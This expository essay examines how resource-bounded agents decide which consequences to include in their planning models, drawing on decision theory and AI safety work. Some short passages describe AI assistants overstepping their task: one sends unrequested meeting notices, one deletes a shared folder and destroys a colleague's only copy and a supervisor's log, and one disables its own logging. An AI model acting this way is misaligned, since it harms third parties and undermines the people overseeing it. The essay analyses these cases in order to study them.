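# How resource-bounded agents choose which consequences to model, and what they leave out

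## What it means to leave a consequence out

A resource-bounded agent is a person, an organisation or a machine with limited time, memory and computing power for working out what to do. No such agent can follow every effect of every possible action, so it plans with a simplified model of its situation, which leaves out some of the real consequences. Decision theorists, economists, psychologists and AI researchers have studied how agents choose, or should choose, what to include in the model. A further question is whether the omitted consequences have something in common, and in particular whether they tend to fall on other people. That question has become more practical as software agents have begun to send email, move meetings and edit records on people's behalf.

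The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), introduced the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along, and the bomb goes off. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. The last robot, R2D1, has a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications so that it can ignore them. R2D1 fails to act because deciding what to consider also takes time.

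The story illustrates the frame problem, a name John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave in 1969 to a technical problem in logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions. A programmer who writes down that painting a thing changes its colour and that moving it changes its position must also write down that painting does not change its position and moving does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N extra statements, so 100 actions and 200 properties need almost 20,000. Logicians have more or less solved that version by formalising the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of how an agent finds the relevant effects of an action without going through all the irrelevant ones. If a robot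 takes a cup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a robot that updates only the facts its goal concerns will miss this. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, thinks the philosophers' versions are only superficially related to the original, but the problem of relevance is real even if he is right.

An agent can leave out a consequence that it knows about, so more knowledge would not solve the problem. Dennett imagines the robot R1D1 with a correct probability for every effect of its actions: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot would still have to find that last number before the fuse ran out. In Dennett's view, a planner needs to ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen portion, without going through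 everything to choose it.

### Decision problems

To say what an agent has left out, one first needs a description of the choice it faces. A decision problem consists of the agent's options, the possible states of the world, the consequence of each option in each state, a probability for each state, and a utility for each consequence (a number for how good or bad it is). Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who can take a bus to an appointment or walk. Traffic may be heavy or light. The bus gets her there early in light traffic, which is worth 1, and very late in heavy traffic, which is worth −2. If she walks she arrives a little late whatever the traffic, which is worth −1. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, where the expected utility of an option A is a sum over the states s:

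EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(A, s) is the utility of A's outcome in that state. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. This is higher than the −1 for walking, so she should take the bus. Walking is better when the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds.

This description says nothing about rain, or about how crowded the bus will be. Whether such gaps matter depends on what the traveller cares about. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a test from the decision theorist James M. Joyce: the description of an outcome is too thin if there is some further circumstance such that the agent would prefer the outcome with it to the same outcome without it. Thoma's own example is a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. A table that lists only whether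 the boat is seaworthy fails the test badly, because she would also care how much money she had. Applied strictly, though, the test produces enormous tables. Bradley makes the practical point that listing every feature of states and outcomes is beyond any real agent, while a list that is too sparse may lack the very feature on which the right choice depends. (Leonard Savage, who founded much of modern decision theory, called the complete problem the grand world and the manageable version a small world.)

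An omission, then, is a consequence that the agent values and that is missing from the model it plans with.

Most plans take more than one step, and for these researchers commonly use a Markov decision process. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, set it out as follows. There is a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A utility function U(s) scores each state. A plan π gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and its value from state s onwards is

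V(s) = U(s) + Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The value of a state is its utility plus the average value of the states the plan leads to next, each calculated the same way. A consequence can be missing from this kind of model in two ways. The transition function may omit it, as when "pull the wagon" moves the wagon and the battery but leaves the bomb where it was. Or the states may not record the details needed to represent it. If a state records only the amount of free disk space, no transition function on those states can represent the loss of a particular file.

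### Side effects, harm to third parties, and oversight

A side effect is a consequence of an action that is not part of the action's goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a set of test tasks for AI office assistants, includes an example in which a user asks an assistant to move the 22 April review to 11 am. The assistant moves it, but also sends unrequested reschedule notices to all the outside partners on the guest list. The paper calls unauthorised changes like this "collateral damage", and it measures only whether a change was authorised, not how bad its results are. That separation is sensible, since the partners may well have been glad of the notice. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) similarly observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, or harms to others, and that nobody needs to avoid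 a side effect that everyone likes.

A third-party harm is a side effect that makes things worse for someone other than the agent and the person it acts for. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe an agent in a simulated workshop that takes a tool from the shared toolshed and carries it until the end of its shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent's own work does not suffer, but anyone else who needs the tool has to wait. The researchers point out that some earlier methods for limiting side effects measured only how an agent's actions changed its own future abilities. Keeping the tool would probably look harmless on such a measure.

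"Worse off" needs a comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. The paper measures the difference against a chosen default action. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug 80% of patients survive, so counting deaths does not distinguish them. But 10% of patients given the risky drug die from it when they would have survived untreated, and the mild drug causes no such deaths. The default also matters a good deal in ordinary cases. If an automatic purge is going to wipe a folder tonight, deleting it this afternoon may harm nobody, because its contents would have been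 lost anyway.

An oversight consequence is an effect on other people's ability to see, judge, correct or stop what the agent does. The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act list such abilities for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises them as being able to monitor, interpret and override the system. The wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes reversing the system's output and halting it with a "stop" button or something similar. An agent that switches off its own logging to run faster has affected oversight, even if it makes no mistakes and causes no financial loss.

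### Clearing a shared drive

An assistant, either a person or a program, has the task of freeing space on a shared drive. It has found a large old folder that it can delete or archive. Archiving moves the contents to cheaper storage where everyone can still access them. Deleting serves the task slightly better, with a task value of 10 compared with 9 for archiving.

Deleting the folder also has consequences outside the task. There is a 0.1 chance that the folder holds a colleague's only copy of some work. Destroying that copy would be a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 5. The folder also certainly contains the activity log that a supervisor reviews, and destroying the log is a loss of 3. The assistant itself assigns these values, on the same scale as the task value, and would count the losses if it considered them.

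| Consequences in the assistant's model | Delete | Archive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value only | 10 | 9 | Delete |
| Task value and the log | 7 | 9 | Archive |
| Task value and the colleague's copy | 5 | 9 | Archive |
| All of them | 2 | 9 | Archive |

On task value alone, deleting is worth 10 and archiving 9, but when the model includes every consequence, deleting is worth 2 and archiving is still worth 9. The 2 is an expected value over two states. With probability 0.1 the colleague has no other copy, and deleting is worth 10 − 50 − 3 = −43; with probability 0.9 she has one, and deleting is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The assistant does not need to foresee everything to choose correctly, since taking account of either the log or the colleague's copy is enough to make archiving the better option.

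The lost file is a third-party harm, compared with leaving the folder alone. The lost log is an oversight consequence, but it is less clear whether losing it also harms anyone, because the supervisor might never have found anything in it. The numbers are invented, and they favor the conclusion that omissions matter, because the advantage of deleting is small and the omitted losses are large. If deleting had been worth 19 for the task, it would still have been the better choice with everything counted, by 11 to 9.

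### Where a consequence gets lost

Suppose the assistant deletes the folder and the colleague's work is lost. An observer cannot tell from the deletion alone what went wrong, because the loss could have been missing from the assistant's objective, its model or its search.

A designer can leave a consequence out of the agent's objective. A software assistant scored only on free disk space will delete the folder however well it predicts the result. Amodei and colleagues attribute side effects to this kind of omission. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but rooms also have electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to penalise every possible disruption individually. They argue that a designer whose objective focuses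 on one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the rest.

A model can also leave out a consequence that the objective covers. In this case, the assistant gives real weight to its colleagues' work, but in its planning model, "delete" only increases free space. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) treats this as a distinct failure, in which a system pursues an objective that matches its user's goals but has bad side effects because it lacks knowledge of its surroundings. Self-driving cars in Boston, for example, were instructed not to run into obstacles, as everybody wanted, and they stopped for seagulls standing in the street. Their software lacked the information that birds will move if a car edges forward, which the developers later added. The model had left out a helpful effect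 of an action, so omitted consequences are not always harms.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also give the example of a car that minimises travel time, drives fast through a puddle and soaks the pedestrians. They blame the limited scope of the car's model, but by their description the model omits the fact that splashing people is undesirable, which looks more like a gap in the objective. They make much the same distinction when they note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without recognising it as something to avoid. Amodei and colleagues recognise that an agent with the right objective can still act badly because its training data are poor or its model is not expressive enough, but they do not classify side effects as failures of this kind.

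Finally, the agent's model may be able to predict the loss, but its search may stop before reaching it. The assistant might know that the log is in the folder, that deleting a folder deletes its contents, and that the supervisor opens the log every Friday. But it stops calculating once it has confirmed that the space will be free, and never puts these facts together. Ho and colleagues distinguish between representing a task and computing a plan. A chess player can have a full representation of the board and the rules and still look only a few moves ahead, and so miss a disaster nine moves away that the representation could have predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of novice chess players, who fail to foresee consequences although they have all the information needed to derive them.

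The boundary between model and search is not perfectly sharp. R1D1 clearly failed at search. Dennett traces R1's mistake to the assumption that an action changes only what its definition lists. A definition of "pull out the wagon" that omits the bomb is a gap in the model, but R1 had the fact about the bomb in memory, which suggests a failure of search as well. Distinguishing what an agent knows from the model it plans with helps here, because someone can know a fact, recall it at once when asked, and still have planned without it.

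How to fix an omission depends on where the consequence was lost. More computing time may recover a consequence that the search did not reach. It does not help if the objective ignores the consequence, or if the model lacks it and the agent keeps searching the same model. When resources are limited, the model is the most important of these three places to look, because planning on a smaller model is one of the main ways a bounded agent saves effort, and even a perfect search of that model will not recover what it leaves out.

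Omission is also different from indifference, in which the agent considers a consequence and gives it no weight. Either could lead an assistant to delete the folder. Telling them apart requires warning the assistant beforehand that the folder may hold a colleague's only copy of a file. Omission is the more likely explanation if the assistant then archives the folder instead, and indifference is more likely if it accepts the warning but still deletes the folder. The assistant may also have considered the file from the start but greatly underestimated the chance of losing it, which is a mistaken belief rather than omission or indifference. The test relies on stated preferences, meaning what the agent says it values or would take into account if a consequence were pointed out. These are imperfect evidence because the assistant may infer from a warning what the person giving it wants and archive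 the folder to please them, whatever weight it would have given the colleague's work on its own.

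## When a simplified problem gives the same answer as the full one

Every usable model leaves out most of what will happen, often without making the decision worse. Someone choosing between taking a bus and walking can safely ignore the price of fish. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954), Savage tried to work out when a person would make the same choice in a simplified "small world" as in the full "grand world". He claimed only to have taken some steps towards an answer.

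### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage introduces decision problems with an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Two states (good or rotten) and three acts give six consequences, one of which is a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

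The table is easy to criticise and easy to extend, with no obvious place to stop. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelette, Savage adds that question to the states, making four. If a spoiled omelette would leave the cook with another decision about breakfast, Savage replaces "break into bowl" with several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

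Savage describes the choice between stopping early and going on with two proverbs. A person who followed the first, "look before you leap", to its limit would make a single decision in his life, choosing a policy that covers every contingency from then on. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He takes the second, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", to mean confining attention to a world so small that one can look before leaping within it. He could not formulate criteria for selecting such worlds and suspected that selecting them is a matter of judgement and experience.

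A later example shows how a simplified problem can hide uncertainty about its consequences. Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The usual analysis treats the enjoyment from each option as guaranteed. But the convertible is fragile, and it will be worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. The money will be worth more if someone in his family falls ill, and less if there is heavy inflation. The value of owning the convertible is therefore uncertain, because it depends on facts that the table doesn't list. In Savage's terms, a small-world consequence is an act in the grand world.

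Savage shows that in any small world that satisfies his axioms, the right utility for the convertible is its average value over everything that might happen, but that the probabilities may still be wrong. In an invented example, Jones has a 50% chance of getting his holiday. The convertible is worth 3 to him if he gets the holiday and 1 if he doesn't, so its average value is 2. He can choose one of two lottery tickets. Ticket A wins the convertible if he gets the holiday, and ticket B wins it in a random draw with probability 0.6. Using the average value, A is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so B looks better. But A wins only when Jones gets his holiday, and then the car is worth 3, so A's true value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and he should take it. To an observer who knew only the car's average value, Jones would seem to believe that the holiday had a probability of 0.75, since 0.75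 × 2 = 1.5.

Savage calls a small world a microcosm if its utilities and probabilities both agree with the grand world's. A pseudo-microcosm satisfies the axioms but may have the wrong probabilities, as with ticket A. The drum causes no trouble because the number drawn has nothing to do with how much Jones will enjoy a car. Savage thought that people would seldom be misled by a pseudo-microcosm. However, he had no way of checking for one without already knowing a good deal about the grand world, and he called this "ground for caution".

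### Disagreements about small worlds

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objects that people construct small worlds rather than find them, and that they also construct the probabilities and preferences they use inside them. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing the real decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes another kind of argument is more convincing. This view fits the two tickets rather well, since the drum is a game of chance and the holiday isn't. It also helps explain why Savage found no general criteria. But what a person leaves out of the small world she constructs can still make her worse off by her own values, so even if Shafer is right, we still need to ask when omissions matter.

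James Joyce, whose test for outcomes that are described too thinly appeared earlier, thinks that a different theory solves the problem. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter of a book first published in 1999, credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". Jeffrey gives values to propositions, and the value of a proposition X is an average over the more specific ways X₁, X₂, … in which it could be true:

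V(X) = Σ P(Xᵢ | X) · V(Xᵢ)

"Jones wins the convertible with ticket A" implies that he gets his holiday, so its value is 3. "Jones wins the convertible with ticket B" doesn't settle whether he gets it, so its value is 2. Ticket A is then worth 1.5 and ticket B 1.2, which are the correct values, and dividing the propositions further doesn't change them.

This works only if the value given to the coarse proposition already equals the average. If an assistant values deleting a folder at 10 because it has considered only disk space, it has left the chance of destroying a colleague's work out of the average. Jeffrey's formula defines the average, but a bounded agent still needs a way to estimate it without going through every case. The choice of decision theory also makes some difference. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, reports Joyce's complaint that David Lewis's version of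 causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. Stern proposes a variant that uses causal models to answer this complaint.

The economist Ken Binmore is more pessimistic. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, he argues that Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility using its own probabilities, is valid only in small worlds. In his sense, a world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them. He attributes this view to Savage, though Savage's text seems to support a weaker claim. Savage found it ridiculous to plan a whole life in detail, and his remedy was to make problems small by restricting attention. Binmore thinks that this remedy does not work for some problems. His claim is most plausible when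 an agent cannot list the relevant possibilities because it has never conceived of some of them.

Hammond (2024), in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees*, considers an agent that cuts off its decision tree because it cannot think any further ahead. At each cut, the agent assigns a number to how good it judges that position to be, in place of the consequences that a complete tree would include. Hammond argues that an extended form of Bayesian rationality is still possible for such an agent. How good its choices are will then depend heavily on how well it evaluates those positions.

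### How large an omission has to be

A small world doesn't have to match the grand world in every respect to be useful. It only has to lead to the same choice, and there is a simple test for that. Write the full value of an option a as V(a) = M(a) + O(a), where M(a) is the value of the consequences in the model and O(a) is the value of those it omits. Suppose the model favours a over b. Then a really is at least as good as b exactly when

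M(a) − M(b) ≥ O(b) − O(a)

If the full value V of an option is the sum of a modelled part and an omitted part, then V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when a's lead over b on the modelled part is at least as large as b's lead over a on the omitted part. The omission therefore does not change which option is better if the omitted part differs between the options by less than the modelled part does.

In the shared-drive example, deleting scores 1 higher than archiving on the modelled consequences, but archiving scores 8 higher on the omitted ones. The omission therefore changes the choice, and the assistant ends up 7 worse off than if it had archived.

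The test depends on how much the omitted consequences differ between the options. If the storage company is about to go bankrupt and the office will lose 100 whichever option the assistant chooses, the assistant can ignore the bankruptcy. If archiving also destroyed the activity log, the loss of 3 would cancel, and only the loss of the colleague's file would still matter. An omitted difference of any size is harmless when it favours the option that already scores best in the model.

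When two options have nearly equal value in the model, almost any omission can reverse their order. But if the omitted value O of each option lies between −ε and ε, the agent loses at most 2ε by following the model. Suppose it chooses a over b. Since b was no better than a in the model, b can actually be better by at most O(b) − O(a), which is at most 2ε.

An agent therefore needs some idea of how much the omitted consequences could differ between its options, but it doesn't need to calculate them exactly.

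### Conditions that guarantee the same answer

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which an agent doesn't need even that estimate. They describe the world with a list of true-or-false propositions. Some describe events outside the agent's control, such as whether the fourth named storm of the year hits Galveston as a force five hurricane. Others describe her own decisions, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She considers only some of each. Let e and d stand for the events and decisions in her model, and e′ and d′ for those outside it. The agent in the paper is unaware of e′ and d′, but the mathematics is the same if she knows about them and leaves them out.

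The first condition is that her full utility has the form

u = u₁(e, d) + u₂(e′, d′) + k · u₁(e, d) · u₂(e′, d′)

where k is a constant and both 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ are always positive. Grant and Quiggin call this multiplicatively separable utility. The second condition is that her beliefs are independent, so that p(e, e′) = p(e) · p(e′). If both hold, the decision that is best in her model is also part of the best complete plan.

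When k = 0 the utilities simply add up, and the first condition is enough. The proof takes two lines:

EU = Σ p(e, e′) · [u₁(e, d) + u₂(e′, d′)]

EU = Σₑ p(e) · u₁(e, d) + Σₑ′ p(e′) · u₂(e′, d′)

The second line follows because u₁ doesn't depend on e′, so summing p(e, e′) over e′ gives p(e), and the same reasoning applies to the other term. The first sum now depends on d but not d′, and the second on d′ but not d. So whatever she does about d′, the total is highest when d maximises the first sum, which is the sum she maximises in her small model. The proof doesn't assume that the modelled and unmodelled events are independent, so it holds however closely they are correlated.

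When k is not zero, the value of a modelled gain depends on outcomes outside the model. The utility then satisfies 1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). If the agent's beliefs about the modelled and unmodelled outcomes are independent, the expected value of this product is the product of two positive expected values, one depending on d and the other on d′, so she can optimise them separately. If her beliefs are not independent, optimising them separately can lead her to the wrong choice.

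Grant and Quiggin's example of the multiplicative case is money under constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude to a given bet doesn't change as she gets richer. Take u(c) = 1 − 2^(−c), where c is her total gain, and suppose the homeowner can sign a contract that pays her 1 if a hurricane strikes and costs her 1 if it doesn't. The chance of a hurricane is 50%. Her model leaves out a flood that also has a 50% chance of happening and would cost her 2. The numbers are invented, and the table shows her expected utility.

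| | Contract alone | With a flood risk independent of the hurricane | With a flood exactly when the hurricane strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sign | −0.25 | −2.125 | −1 |

In her small model, she should refuse the contract, and refusing is still right if the flood is unrelated to the hurricane. If the two occur together, the contract works as insurance and she should sign it. An observer who saw only the contract might think her reckless for signing. Grant and Quiggin cite an argument by Bordley and Hazen (1992) that, when conditions like these fail, a person's preferences within the small world may no longer fit expected utility theory.

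Grant and Quiggin conclude that when the conditions hold, nobody should tell the agent about the possibilities she has missed, because the information would give her more to calculate without changing what she does. But they describe the conditions as "quite stringent". When the conditions fail, an outsider who points out a missing possibility may make her better off.

### Why side effects fall outside the guarantee

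The conditions require the unmodelled utility u₂ to depend only on unmodelled events and unmodelled decisions, which rules out side effects of modelled actions. Whether the colleague loses her file depends on whether the folder holds her only copy, which is an unmodelled event, and on whether the assistant deletes the folder, which is a modelled decision. The omitted utility therefore has the form w(e′, d), and the second sum in the proof becomes Σₑ′ p(e′) · w(e′, d). This sum changes with d, so the assistant can no longer find the best d from the first sum alone.

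The result still does not apply if we treat "destroy the colleague's file" as a separate unmodelled decision. Grant and Quiggin's set-up assumes that the agent can combine any modelled decision with any unmodelled one, but the assistant cannot delete the folder and keep the file inside it.

The guarantee does cover unrelated decisions. An assistant clearing a drive can ignore whether to order more printer paper, as long as neither task affects the other. But a shared budget can connect decisions that look unrelated. If Jones spends his thousand dollars on the car, he cannot spend it later on a doctor, so the medical decision he left out of his model is not independent of the decision about the car.

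Third-party harms and oversight consequences, as defined earlier, are effects of the agent's own actions, so the theorem does not in general justify leaving them out, unless they would be the same under every option. Leaving them out doesn't always lead to a bad choice, because Grant and Quiggin's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The omitted gap may be smaller than the modelled one, but the agent needs a reason to think so, and the separability of the problem doesn't provide one.

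### Ignoring very improbable outcomes

A common way to simplify a decision is to ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines noticing while cooking that an ingredient is missing. He would think about how long the trip to the shops takes and whether they are open, but probably not about causing a fatal accident on the way. Risk managers call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*. In the formal version of this rule, the agent chooses a threshold probability t and discards each of an action's outcomes that has a probability below t. The agent then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 and calculates expected utility as usual.

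The rule stops remote possibilities from determining a decision. In one of Smith's cases, a stranger demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, the expected number of deaths from refusing is several, and standard expected utility theory recommends handing over the wallet. If the rule's threshold is above one in a billion, he can ignore the threat and keep his wallet.

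The rule saves less thinking than one might hope, because the agent has to list the outcomes and their probabilities before it can discard any. The robot that listed irrelevant implications in order to ignore them had a similar problem. Smith discusses the philosopher Lee-Stronach's alternative of leaving improbable outcomes out of the model from the start. He objects that this hides the omission in the way the model was built. If new evidence makes one of those outcomes more likely, the model lacks the information needed to put it back.

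A more basic problem is that what the rule lets the agent ignore depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Smith imagines that he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, and half of these have blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. Suppose the threshold is one in 15,000. If he counts "releases asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is above the threshold and he must consider it. If he lists blue and brown dust separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and he can ignore both, even though the wall is just as dangerous. Standard expected utility doesn't have this problem, provided that the utility of the combined outcome is the average of its parts' utilities.

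Someone who records the exact quantity and chemistry of the dust can divide the results of drilling into millions of outcomes, all below the rule's probability threshold. The rule then discards every outcome, and the expected utility is undefined. This is a problem for the idea that the finer description should win because it contains more information, for which Smith cites both Joyce and Thoma. Lee-Stronach suggests comparing each outcome's probability with that of the other outcomes in the model. This stops the rule from discarding everything, but if the agent divides the outcomes into equally likely pieces, none is improbable compared with the rest and the rule discards nothing.

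The gap test handles the asbestos better, as long as the agent applies it to everything it leaves out together. Suppose the painting is worth 1 and releasing either kind of dust means a loss of 15,000. The expected loss is 0.75 from blue dust and 0.75 from brown. Each is smaller than the value of the painting, so leaving out either kind would look safe if it were the only one. Together they come to 1.5, so the agent shouldn't drill. Savage made a similar comparison when he discussed statisticians who assume that the penalty for an error grows with its square. The assumption is unreasonable for enormous errors, but he thought these so improbable that misjudging their penalty does little harm compared with the simplicity gained.

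However, if agents weigh probability against size, the stranger's nuclear threat becomes a problem again, since he can always describe a larger disaster. Smith also thinks probability is the wrong basis for deciding what to ignore. He would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite the tiny chance of killing someone. But he would not get them by pointing a randomly chosen revolver at an innocent person and pulling the trigger, even if only one of an enormous number of revolvers was loaded, making a death less likely than on the drive. He proposes a non-probabilistic measure, normic risk, to separate the two cases.

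## What an agent can know about a consequence before modelling it

An agent can safely leave out a consequence that would not have changed its choice. But it has to judge this before working the consequence out, since otherwise leaving it out saves no computation.

The economist Herbert Simon studied such limits under the name bounded rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, summarise his objection to the standard economic model as being that real economic agents have limited time and powers of deliberation. Simon focused mainly on satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and deliberates only until it finds an option that meets it. An assistant that needs to free 50 gigabytes would delete the first folder it found that was large enough. This saves the work of comparing every option, but the aspiration level covers only what the agent thought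 to include. A target of 50 gigabytes gives the assistant no reason to check who else uses the folder.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes a related puzzle that Savage raised in 1967. According to expected utility theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit first, because it follows logically from what she already knows, even if the calculation takes more effort than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard that allows for it. He called ordinary expected-utility maximisation type I rationality, and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

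### The value of considering

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied Good's idea to single steps of reasoning. Their value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from carrying out a computation, minus what the computation costs. The same definition works for thinking about a consequence c:

VC(c) = E[V(a₁) − V(a₀)] − cost(c)

Here a₀ is the option the agent would choose now, a₁ is the option it would choose after considering c, and V is the value of an option. The agent doesn't yet know what it will find, so it averages over the possibilities. If considering c leaves the choice as it was, then a₁ = a₀ and the improvement is zero. The formula therefore reduces to

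VC(c) = (probability of a reversal) × (average gain from a reversal) − cost(c)

In the shared-drive example, archiving was better than deleting by 7 once the model included everything. Suppose the assistant has not yet considered what is in the folder, but thinks there is a 0.2 chance that doing so would reverse its choice and gain 7. The expected gain from considering the contents is then 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, before subtracting the effort of inspecting them. If the chance is 0.05, the expected gain is only 0.35. If that effort is equivalent to a loss of 1, the assistant should inspect the folder in the first case but not in the second, and the break-even probability is one in seven. The calculation counts only reversals, so, as in the gap test, the assistant can safely ignore even a terrible consequence if considering it would not change the choice.

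The assistant has to estimate the probability that the folder matters, here 0.2, before it looks inside. At that stage it can mostly know about the type of case: how old the folder is, how many people have opened it, and how often similar folders have mattered. If one such folder in five matters but the assistant believes that one in twenty does, it will skip an inspection worth 1.4 units on average to save the 1 unit that inspecting takes. It then loses an average of 0.4 units each time, even though it calculates correctly from its estimate.

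Underestimates are also harder to correct than overestimates. An assistant that expects too much from inspecting folders will inspect a lot of them, find nothing, and learn to inspect fewer. One that expects too little will delete folders without inspecting them, and will discover its mistake only if somebody complains.

### Deciding what to think about

Making the estimates takes thought too. Suppose there are 100 consequences the assistant might consider, and estimating the value of considering each one lowers its payoff by 0.02. The estimates then lower the payoff by 2 in total, which is more than the 1.4 it gains from considering the useful consequence. The assistant could try to work out which estimates are worth making, but that decision also takes thought, and so on without end.

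Lipman's reply to this regress starts with a choice between $100 and a prize worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number, so the answer follows from what he knows, but the calculation is hard and he doesn't know the answer. Lipman represents him as uncertain about it. Besides picking one of the two options, the agent can try to test the number on a calculator, though he may be unsure whether the calculator can handle it. To find a better method, he could buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but he may be unsure how well those would work. Each round adds ways to reduce his uncertainty, along with further uncertainty about those methods.

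Lipman proves that this growing sequence of problems reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those same options. (In general, the sequence has to continue beyond the infinitely many steps 1, 2, 3 and so on.) The proof requires a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Without one, the possible computations would always outnumber the states that describe the agent's uncertainty, and there would be no fixed point. At the fixed point, the agent chooses whatever looks best to him. The economist, not the agent, goes through the sequence, in order to describe the agent's problem correctly.

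This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to assume that a limited agent chooses the best way to think, but it is much less useful to the agent. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given and allows them to be badly wrong, so an assistant that puts the chance of a reversal at 0.05 when it should be 0.2 still counts as choosing optimally. He regards how these perceptions form as an important and difficult problem. Even the order of the options could affect them. An agent with a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but may well miss this if the second is moved to row 20,000. We would need a theory of the perceptions that Lipman assumes to explain which consequences an agent leaves out.

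A practical agent can cut off the regress by valuing each step of thinking as if it had to act immediately afterwards. It takes the most valuable step and stops when no step is worth the effort. This method takes little computation, but it undervalues steps that pay off only in combination, either because one makes the other possible or because their results matter only together. For example, reading the names of the files in the folder may not be enough to change the assistant's mind, and the assistant can't check for backups until it knows those names. The method therefore gives each step a value near zero, even though taking them in that order might well reverse the decision.

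An agent can also learn in advance which kinds of thinking tend to be worthwhile. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) notes that selecting computations optimally is itself intractable. However, the value of the information from thinking lies between two quantities that are easier to work with: the one-step value, and the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain if it could learn everything relevant. The paper uses this fact in an algorithm that searches for a good policy for selecting computations.

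Russell and Subramanian take a different approach, which is to judge the agent's whole program. They point out that finding the best deliberation for a single decision is often harder than the decision itself, so no real program could meet Good's standard if we applied it to one decision at a time. On their definition, an agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program available to it:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

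V(l, M, E) measures how well program l performs on machine M in environment E. It needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that computes for too long acts late and scores badly.

Suppose the assistant has 100 folders to clear, and its score is measured relative to deleting them all unread. Considering a folder's contents takes 1 point off the score. For 20 of the folders, doing so would reverse the assistant's choice and add 7 points. These numbers are invented.

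| Program | Folders considered | Reversals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consider every folder | 100 | 20 | 140 − 100 = 40 |
| Estimate the value of considering each folder first, at 0.5 per estimate | 20 | 20 | 140 − 20 − 50 = 70 |
| Consider only folders that several people have opened | 40 | 18 | 126 − 40 = 86 |

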